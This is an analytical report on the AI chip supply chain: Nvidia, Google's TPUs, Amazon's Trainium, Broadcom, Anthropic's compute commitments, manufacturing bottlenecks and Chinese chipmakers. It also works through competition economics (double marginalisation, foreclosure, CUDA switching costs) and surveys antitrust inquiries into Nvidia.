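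Nvidia's changing terms for its largest customers can also mislead. For most of 2025, it attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to large cloud providers, a group that Epoch AI takes to include Oracle but not Meta. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia said that slightly over half came from hyperscalers, a group that included Meta. The largest buyers' share had fallen by several percentage points, but it would appear steady to a reader who treated the two groups as the same.

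The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that they were among the three largest users.

| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
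| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Google, Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 31% of the world total. Google DeepMind used only about a third of what its parent company owned, because Google also needs chips for its other products and cloud customers. Google's lead in ownership therefore doesn't mean its researchers have more computing power than OpenAI's. But it does let Google decide how much of its own capacity to rent to competitors, a choice OpenAI lacks.

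### From in-house use to outside sale

Google first used TPUs only for its own services, then rented them out through its cloud. In 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that Google would also start selling complete TPU systems to several customers, including Anthropic.

The million Ironwood TPUs in Anthropic's first large order have a combined peak speed equal to about 2.3 million H100s, nearly twice the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The 400,000 that Anthropic was to buy rather than rent equal about 930,000 H100s. Epoch AI has so far counted every TPU as Google's, but plans to change this now that other companies are buying them.

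Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to take about 3.5 gigawatts of additional TPU capacity from 2027, its largest computing commitment up to then, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. For comparison, OpenAI's total computing capacity was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Contracts often state capacity in gigawatts of electrical power, which doesn't determine the number or generation of chips the customer will get.

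Amazon rents out Trainium through its cloud. Two weeks after the TPU deal, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The $100 billion probably wouldn't pay for all 5 gigawatts. Anthropic's first gigawatt or so of TPU systems needed about $35 billion in loans, and at that price 5 gigawatts would cost $175 billion before buildings or electricity. Trainium is cheaper, but the $100 billion still looks like a minimum payment and the 5 gigawatts like a maximum.

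OpenAI rents computing power and has also commissioned its own chip. Broadcom has begun shipping the first generation, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. This gives OpenAI a source of computing power that neither Nvidia nor a competing cloud company designed, but it still needs Broadcom to deliver the chips and someone to house them.

In the same quarter, Broadcom began shipping Google's TPU 8i, one of several eighth-generation versions. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told investors that the chip performs as well as or better than Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Broadcom has an interest in that claim because it supplies the chip, and the Ironwood tests showed that such comparisons depend heavily on the number format and the response time.

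### Nvidia's growth and its investments

Nvidia's largest customers include its most serious rivals, but its sales have kept growing. Revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, slightly more than double the figure a year earlier. The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for 52% of it.

Even the companies with the most successful in-house chips buy from Nvidia. By August 2024 Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s, worth about $15 billion, according to a press report that Epoch AI cites. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion worth of Blackwell racks, according to another report from January 2025. Cloud customers ask for Nvidia's chips more than any others, so a cloud company that stopped offering them would lose business. One analyst also thinks Google has had to buy many GPUs because it can't get enough TPUs.

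In-house chips have therefore reduced Nvidia's share of a fast-growing market without reducing its sales. They could reduce its sales if demand slowed, because a cloud company that had to cut spending would have good reason to keep its cheaper in-house chips fully used and buy fewer of Nvidia's.

Nvidia has responded partly by investing in AI developers. In November 2025, Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft promised up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Microsoft gets most of its AI computing power from Nvidia chips, so some of that $30 billion should return to Nvidia as chip orders. If a third of it did, Nvidia would receive $10 billion in sales, the most it promised to invest, and earn about $7.5 billion in gross profit at its recent margin. It would also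 own shares in Anthropic.

Nvidia also supports cloud companies by renting back chips it has sold them. Its own cloud service runs mostly on such chips, according to Epoch AI. The arrangement gives Nvidia an early sale and the buyer a reliable customer. The sums are still small. Nvidia's software and cloud services together brought in about $2 billion in 2024, compared with $100 billion from its computing products as a whole.

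Another response is to absorb a competitor. Groq, a start-up that designs chips for very quick answers, had told investors to expect $500 million in revenue for 2025. Nvidia then took over much of its business in what Epoch AI calls a quasi-acquisition.

### What AI developers gain and what they owe

Anthropic now has agreements with most of the major suppliers.

| Supplier | Capacity or spending | Suppliers' investment in Anthropic |
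|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts, more than $100 billion | $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more |
| Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 | – |
| Microsoft, with Nvidia | $30 billion | Up to $15 billion |
| AMD | Up to 2 gigawatts from 2027 | Up to $5 billion |

The AMD terms come from Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out*. Anthropic says that using several kinds of chip lets it match each job to the most suitable one and makes its service more resilient.

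A common worry about such deals is circular finance, in which suppliers lend or give customers the money to buy their products. The investments in Anthropic in the table total at most $45 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments in the same filing at roughly $800 billion, presumably because the two totals include different obligations. The suppliers' investments would cover only 6–8% of either total, so customers, lenders and other investors will have to provide nearly all the money.

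Anthropic could struggle to pay if its growth stopped. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has promised to pay for years of capacity, while its customers can leave at any time. By Mowshowitz's reading, it had $131 billion on hand when it filed, about a quarter of the lower estimate of its commitments.

Anthropic's right to the additional TPU capacity depends on its continued commercial success, according to a Broadcom filing summarised in Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*. This condition limits what Broadcom and Google would lose if Anthropic did badly, but Anthropic could then lose access to computing power just when it needed better models to win customers back.

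AI developers also depend on competitors other than Google for computing power. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, has started renting data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. A cloud company has a strong reason to keep a tenant that pays billions of dollars a year, but in a shortage it has to choose between giving new chips to its own models and giving them to its tenant's.

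Anthropic would depend less on cloud companies if it set up its own data centres, as it plans to. It would still need chips from Broadcom, Amazon, Nvidia or AMD, and it would take on more of the risk of building too much.

### Smaller buyers and clouds

AMD is the main alternative to Nvidia for companies too small to design their own chips. It sold more than $5 billion of AI chips in 2024, but Epoch AI attributes most of those sales to Meta and Microsoft.

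Smaller buyers also seem to pay more. Estimates collected by Epoch AI put a rack of 72 GB200s at $3.2 million for the largest cloud companies and $3.5 million for smaller ones, a difference of 9%. Apple, which buys few AI chips compared with the cloud companies, reportedly paid $3.7–4 million for each GB300 rack, which the bank HSBC estimates normally sells for $3 million. The Apple comparison mixes two sources and may involve different equipment, so the 9% figure is more reliable.

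Outside the largest companies, developers have made little use of cloud providers' own chips for training. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. Many leading developers had trained at least one model on Nvidia's chips, while Google and a few others accounted for most TPU use. The analysis relied on voluntary disclosures and covered only training, so it can't show how many developers run finished models on TPUs or Trainium.

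Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, the share of computing power held by owners outside the top five fell from 37% to 29%. The amount they held still grew a lot because the world total was growing so fast. Customers outside the top five also led the growth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. The success of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium may help small clouds if it leaves more Nvidia chips for other buyers, but it would help much less if Google and Amazon use their cheaper chips to charge prices that clouds relying on Nvidia's chips can't match.

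### Broadcom's position and risks

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all use custom chips that Broadcom supplies, so Broadcom profits whichever of them does best. It has also agreed to develop and supply Google's future TPUs until 2031. Broadcom expects $21.7 billion in AI chip revenue in its fourth fiscal quarter of 2026 (Constellation Research, *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*), which would be more than in all of 2025.

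Google can limit how much Broadcom charges. TrendForce (2025) reports that Google has brought in MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, as a second partner for TPUs. Broadcom's large margin on each chip gives Google a reason to shift work elsewhere. HSBC expected Google to provide 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026, down from about 90% the year before, so Broadcom remains heavily dependent on one customer.

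Broadcom also takes on some of its customers' financial risk. Lenders have provided roughly $35 billion to buy the first TPU systems that Anthropic leases. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom has agreed to support much of this financing, under certain conditions, if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders can therefore rely partly on Broadcom's finances, which helped Anthropic borrow before its revenue matched its plans. But if Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose a major customer and have to support its debts at the same time.

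This arrangement may become much larger. Broadcom plans to work with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $700 billion, or eight years of Broadcom's AI chip revenue at the rate it forecasts for the end of 2026.

### Shared limits on manufacturing

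Buying Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs protects a developer against a design fault or price rise at any one company. It offers much less protection against a manufacturing shortage, because the same few factories make all these chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC accounts for about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips (range 85–95%). Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all depend on the same two generations of its manufacturing process. Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, so an earthquake or blockade there would affect all four companies.

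The chips also share TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines. Analysts estimate that their capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and they expected it to reach 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026. Based on the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew 1.9-fold in 2025 and would grow 1.4-fold in 2026.

If packaging capacity keeps growing at the 2026 rate of 1.43-fold a year, total computing power can keep growing 2.5-fold a year only if each packaged wafer provides about 1.75 times as much computing power as the year before (2.5 / 1.43), compared with 1.3 times in 2025. Faster chips can supply part of this gain, but many of them use more silicon and memory in each package, so fewer fit on a wafer.

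A new chip design doesn't add packaging capacity. If Google wants more TPUs than TSMC's expansion allows, some other customer has to get less. Companies that can reserve capacity early and pay in advance have the advantage over new entrants, which have to wait even if their designs are better.

High-bandwidth memory is another shared limit. Sales nearly doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but Epoch AI thinks memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production late that year. Large buyers can stockpile it. Nvidia held $3.8 billion in raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that memory made up most of the share meant for AI chips.

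Different chip designs can make better use of scarce parts, though they don't increase the supply. The TPU v6e, for example, has a similar peak 8-bit speed to the H100 but uses less than half as many stacks of memory. When memory is short, a manufacturer could therefore supply more peak computing power by making v6e chips. This would help with training and prompt reading, but much less with generating text.

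### Huawei and China's separate supply chain

The main supply chain that doesn't depend on TSMC is in China, but it is small and has relied partly on imported components. Epoch AI's best estimate is that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, with a combined peak speed equal to that of 530,000 H100s. Broadcom shipped nearly four times as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

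Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 chips for 2025 and the research firm Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department estimated only 200,000. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Until the US tightened its controls, Huawei used silicon from TSMC and imported memory. If Epoch AI's explanation and its estimate of total output are both right, about three quarters of the 2025 chips depended on foreign parts, and Huawei will have to greatly expand domestic production just to maintain its output.

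Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chips in 2025, up from 25,000 the year before. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them with an older process, and each has about a quarter of an H100's 8-bit speed. The year's sales were therefore equivalent to fewer than 30,000 H100s. Cambricon reportedly aims to produce 500,000 chips in 2026, including a newer model.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Using customs data and including chips made in China, it estimates that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. Smuggling could explain much of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of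 China's total. That would put the total at roughly 2 million, or 10% of the world's. But the range for smuggling is very wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Neither estimate includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. US export policy could change the balance quickly. At the end of 2025, Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock that it probably intended to sell in China once the US allowed it. Measured by peak 8-bit speed, those chips would provide more computing power than all the Ascend chips Huawei made that year.

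China's largest data centres also have far less computing capacity than the American ones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Among the notable developers in Hugging Face's analysis, only Zhipu AI had disclosed training a model on Huawei's chips.

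## Competition theory and official investigations

Google and Amazon supply chips to AI developers they also compete with, and Nvidia has moved from chips into cloud services, software and investments in AI developers. Economists call this vertical integration, where one company owns successive stages of supply. It can make the final product cheaper because fewer companies add a profit margin, but it can also let the owner of one stage hold back competitors at the next.

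### One margin or two

Suppose one company has a monopoly on chips and another has a monopoly on renting them out. Demand is *P* = 100 − *Q*, where *P* is the rental price and *Q* is the quantity. Each chip costs 20 to make, and renting it out adds no cost.

If the cloud pays a wholesale price *w*, its profit is (100 − *Q* − *w*) × *Q*, which is highest when *Q* = (100 − *w*) / 2. The chip maker can predict this, so it chooses *w* to maximise (*w* − 20) × (100 − *w*) / 2, which gives *w* = 60. The cloud then rents out 20 units at a price of 80. The chip maker earns 800 and the cloud earns 400.

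A single company that owned both stages would maximise (100 − *Q* − 20) × *Q*. It would rent out 40 units at 60 each and earn 1,600. The price would be 25% lower than with separate companies, the quantity would double, and total profit would rise by a third. The separate cloud sets its price too high because it ignores the 40 in profit that the chip maker loses on each unit the cloud doesn't rent out.

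The benefit depends on assumptions that fit the AI industry poorly. The table changes them one at a time.

| Arrangement | Wholesale price | Rental price | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate monopolists | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Cloud negotiates a 30% discount | 42 | 71 | 29 |
| One chip maker, three rival clouds | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| One chip maker, very many rival clouds | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| One integrated company | – | 60 | 40 |
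| Any of these, with only enough parts for 20 units | – | 80 | 20 |

Large clouds negotiate with Nvidia, so they don't have to accept whatever price it sets. A chip maker and a cloud could get the full benefit of integration without integrating if their contract had the chip maker sell at its cost of 20 and collect a fixed fee. The cloud would then choose a rental price of 60 on its own.

Competition among clouds also shrinks the second margin. The row with three clouds assumes that each decides how much to rent out, taking the others' quantities as given. This competition eliminates half of the excess price, leaving less for integration to remove.

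Scarcity matters most at present. If TSMC's packaging lines and the memory makers can supply only enough parts for 20 units, customers pay 80 no matter who owns the chip maker. Integration then affects who gets the profit but does not change the price.

In-house chips also remove only part of the first margin, since Google pays Broadcom's margin instead of Nvidia's.

### Building a chip or buying a chip maker

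A cloud that designs its own chip adds a source of supply, which the textbook example leaves out. In the case of three clouds, if one makes its own chips at a cost of 20, the merchant chip maker's most profitable price falls from 60 to 40, because the other two clouds could not compete at 60. The rental price falls from 70 to 50, and the quantity rises from 30 to 50. The two clouds without their own chips earn the same as before, since their costs fall by as much as their prices. The chip maker's profit falls from 1,200 to 400.

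In this example, the chip maker's gross margin drops from 67% to 50%, but Nvidia's has stayed at about 75%. One likely reason is the chip shortage, because a company that can sell every chip it makes has little need to cut prices. Another is that many customers can't easily use other chips. In either case, most of the savings from in-house chips have probably gone to the companies that own the chips and to the few large developers able to bargain for a share.

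Unlike designing a new chip, buying an existing chip maker can remove an independent competitor. Authorities therefore have more reason to worry about Nvidia's acquisitions than about the mere existence of Google's TPU.

### When refusing a competitor pays

Economists use the term foreclosure for conduct that cuts competitors off from supplies or customers. To foreclose a rival, an integrated company needs both the ability and a financial reason to do so. Suppose a cloud provider rents chips to a rival AI developer and earns $40 for each of the rival's customers. It would earn $100 from each customer who used its own model instead. If it refuses to rent to the rival, it loses $40 on every customer and gains $100 on each one who switches to its model, so refusal is profitable only if more than 40% switch.

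Refusal is much more attractive during a shortage, because the cloud can rent any chips it doesn't need to another tenant at the same price. It loses nothing on customers who go elsewhere, so refusal is profitable if any of the rival's customers switch to the cloud. If only 10% switch, the cloud earns an average of 46 for each of the rival's former customers (10% × 100 + 90% × 40), compared with 40 before.

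Even then, a cloud provider has reasons to keep supplying a competing AI developer. Anthropic can rent from several suppliers, so a refusal by Google would not put it out of business or send many of its customers to Google. Google has also invested in Anthropic, and a refusal would reduce the value of that investment. Long contracts limit what a provider can withhold, and a provider known for cutting off customers would struggle to find new ones. These protections are weaker for a small developer with one supplier and no long contract.

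Outright refusal to supply a competitor is also easier to prove than poor service. A cloud provider could supply chips to a competitor late, offer it only older ones or put little work into the software it needs. During a shortage, outsiders might not be able to tell whether the provider is favouring its own models or planning sensibly. A company doesn't exclude anyone merely by using a data centre it built for its own researchers.

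### CUDA and the cost of leaving Nvidia

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. It includes debugging tools, large libraries of ready-made kernels, and a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip. Most AI researchers write in PyTorch and never use CUDA directly. But when their program multiplies two matrices on an Nvidia chip, PyTorch calls a CUDA kernel that engineers have spent years improving.

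To move a program to another chip, engineers need an equivalent for every kernel it uses. They also have to replace the software that moves data between chips, check that small differences in rounding don't harm the model, and tune everything again for speed. This work is a switching cost, a one-time expense of changing supplier that is separate from the price of the new chips.

The cost of switching away from Nvidia matters much more to small buyers. Suppose, for illustration, that switching takes $20 million of engineering and the new chips do the same work for 30% less. A company that spends $1 billion a year on chips recovers the cost in about 24 days. One that spends $10 million a year needs almost seven years, and both kinds of chip will be obsolete by then. Nvidia can therefore charge its smaller customers more before they leave, although a small company running a common model may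 find that someone else has already done most of the engineering. France's competition authority warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA in a 2024 study, according to *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Customers chose CUDA partly because it works well, and Nvidia paid to develop it, so a high switching cost isn't evidence of wrongdoing. Competition law becomes relevant if Nvidia deliberately makes other companies' equipment work worse with its own, or uses contracts to stop customers from trying alternatives.

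### Are compilers and AI-written code lowering the cost?

Open compilers such as OpenAI's Triton let engineers write a kernel once and compile it for more than one company's chips. AI coding agents can translate existing kernels or write new ones. If these tools cut the $20 million cost in the example to $2 million, the smaller company would recover it in eight months.

Some evidence supports the claim that leaving Nvidia has become easier. Anthropic already uses three families of chips, and Google's Ironwood kept pace with Nvidia's B200 in SemiAnalysis' public test. But Anthropic has exceptional engineers, and Ironwood's software still lacked some features in that test.

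Getting a program to run is also much easier than getting it to run fast. The Shenzhen team that post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's chips would have needed almost three times as many chips if it had stopped at its first working version. A compiler may give a buyer only the equivalent of that first version.

AI-written code may strengthen Nvidia's position, since doubleAI's threefold speedup was on Nvidia's B200s. Tools of this kind can make a competitor's chip usable, but they can also make Nvidia's chips faster, so their effect on the choice between the two is unclear. Agents still need experts' help with new kinds of optimisation, where an unfamiliar chip is likely to cause the most trouble.

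The switching cost has probably fallen for popular open models and for large buyers. A better test would give outside engineers the same set of unusual programs each year and record how many hours they need to reach, say, 90% of the speed per dollar they had on Nvidia's chips. A successful port alone shows that switching is possible, but not that it now takes less work.

### What authorities have found

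The investigations are at very different stages, and most of the claims against Nvidia are still allegations or questions.

| Authority | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission staff | Cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers | Study from January 2025, with no finding of a violation |
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's sales practices, deals and investments | Investigation reported by the press |
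| US Justice Department | Nvidia's Groq deal | Inquiry reported by the press |
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face | Questions before the deal closes |
| French competition authority | Nvidia | Investigation near its end, no ruling announced |
| Chinese market regulator | Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox | Conditional approval in 2020, preliminary finding of a violation in 2025, no final finding |

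None of these inquiries is about Google's or Amazon's in-house chips.

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a Federal Trade Commission staff report, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares in the developers or rights to part of their revenue, and some had also obtained exclusive rights or a say in certain decisions. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud.

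The staff warned that such partnerships could make computing power and engineers harder for other developers to get, raise the cost of switching clouds for the partner developers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about them. The staff did not conclude that any company had broken the law. Microsoft replied that its partnership with OpenAI had encouraged investment and innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic have since signed large contracts with several suppliers, so the warning about switching now seems less applicable to those two. It may still apply to developers with less bargaining power.

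The Justice Department's general investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden. It covers the company's deals, its stakes in other firms and whether it pressured chip buyers, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). In November 2026, *Semafor: US-Justiz ermittelt auch kartellrechtlich gegen Nvidia* (Seyfferth, 2026) summarised a report of three Justice Department matters that could concern Nvidia, one of them an antitrust investigation.

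The Groq inquiry is about the form of Nvidia's deal with the start-up. Nvidia licensed Groq's chip technology non-exclusively and hired its founder and several other executives, but didn't buy the company. Companies must report large mergers to the authorities in advance, whereas a licence followed by hiring looks like two ordinary business decisions. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reports that the department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could seek fines but is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal.

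Nvidia's spokesperson called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Stanciuc points out that the spokesperson defended the result without answering whether Nvidia chose the structure to avoid a review. The department would have to argue that the deal worked as a merger even though Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. Nvidia's case would be stronger if another chip maker licensed that technology and released a competing product.

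The department wants to know whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, would let Nvidia control a basic distribution point for AI and use it against competitors. Hugging Face maintains tools for running models on other companies' chips. Nvidia could make it harder to leave CUDA by letting those tools fall behind, without refusing to supply anyone. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Both Nvidia and the department declined to comment on the inquiry.

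Nvidia has put more than $170 billion at risk to support AI cloud companies, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. In August 2026, Nvidia reportedly stopped offering these companies financing in exchange for a share of revenue, less than two months after introducing it. The Datatech Times' *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals over antitrust fears* (2026) attributes the pause to legal risk, and LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) also describes a risk of legal action over such financing. Neither the risk nor the pause shows that the financing was illegal.

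This kind of support could increase competition among cloud providers by helping small clouds buy chips and compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But it could reduce competition among chipmakers, because if a cloud can get the money only by buying Nvidia's chips, AMD has to match the loan as well as offer a better chip.

French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 during a broader inquiry into cloud computing, and later opened a case on Nvidia itself. In July 2026 the chief investigator at France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, said the case was nearing its end but gave no date for a ruling. On 4 December the authority co-hosted a meeting of G7 competition agencies on the key inputs into AI (Autorité de la concurrence, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

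### China and the Mellanox conditions

China's case is the furthest advanced. It began with a vertical integration, Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of equipment that connects servers. The State Administration for Market Regulation, China's competition authority, feared that Nvidia could force customers to buy chips and network equipment together, refuse to supply them, or make its products work badly with competitors' equipment. It also worried that Nvidia would misuse other manufacturers' confidential information, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal*.

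The regulator approved the purchase with seven conditions, two of them confidential. The public ones prohibit Nvidia from forcing customers to buy products as a bundle and require it to keep supplying China on fair and non-discriminatory terms. They also require Nvidia's chips to work with other companies' network equipment, and Mellanox's equipment to work with other companies' chips. Since April 2026 Nvidia has been able to apply to have the conditions removed, but they remain binding until the regulator agrees.

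The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated both the competition law and the 2020 conditions, and said it would investigate further, as Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025) reported. The regulator had not announced a final finding by early December 2026, according to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026). The law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's revenue from the previous year.

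Nvidia told Caixin Global (2025) that it "competes on merit". In later filings, it said the findings concerned its compliance with US export controls, which required it to sell less powerful products to China. If that is the whole basis for the case, Nvidia faced incompatible demands from two governments, and the finding is weak evidence that it chose to exclude anyone. Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) notes that the announcement came during trade negotiations with the United States. That timing invites suspicion of a political motive. Such a motive wouldn't make the finding wrong, but outsiders can't judge the finding without the regulator's detailed reasons.

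The old conditions have since become controversial in the United States for a different reason. Primack (2026) reports in *Nvidia's secret deal with China* that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told members of Congress the company had also promised to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel. Primack suggests that continued access to Mellanox equipment helped DeepSeek get more out of its restricted chips. Faster links would help, because much of DeepSeek-V3's design dealt with slow ones. But Nvidia had commercial reasons to sell that equipment anyway, so the conditions may have made little difference.

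### Telling cheaper supply from exclusion

A competitor can lose market share because customers switch to a cheaper product or because someone has cut off its supplies. The falling share alone doesn't show which happened, so more specific facts would help.

| What to observe | Suggests cheaper supply | Suggests exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rental prices after a cloud adds in-house chips | Fall for outside customers too | Stay high while competitors get less capacity |
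| Deliveries during a shortage | Similar delays for all tenants with similar contracts | Longer delays for tenants with competing models |
| Discounts and financing | Depend on quantity or the customer's credit | Depend on not buying from a competitor |
| Performance with other companies' equipment | Stable or improving after software updates | Worse, with no technical reason |
| Hugging Face's support for other chips | Continues at the same pace | Falls behind after the purchase |

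Prices and performance are partly public, and independent benchmarks could track them. Delivery dates and discount terms are mostly in private contracts, which authorities can demand but researchers can't. Even if authorities had the contracts, a cloud provider that turned a competitor away could plausibly blame the chip shortage. If chips became plentiful, it could no longer do so, and refusing would mean giving up rental income for no obvious reason except to weaken a rival.
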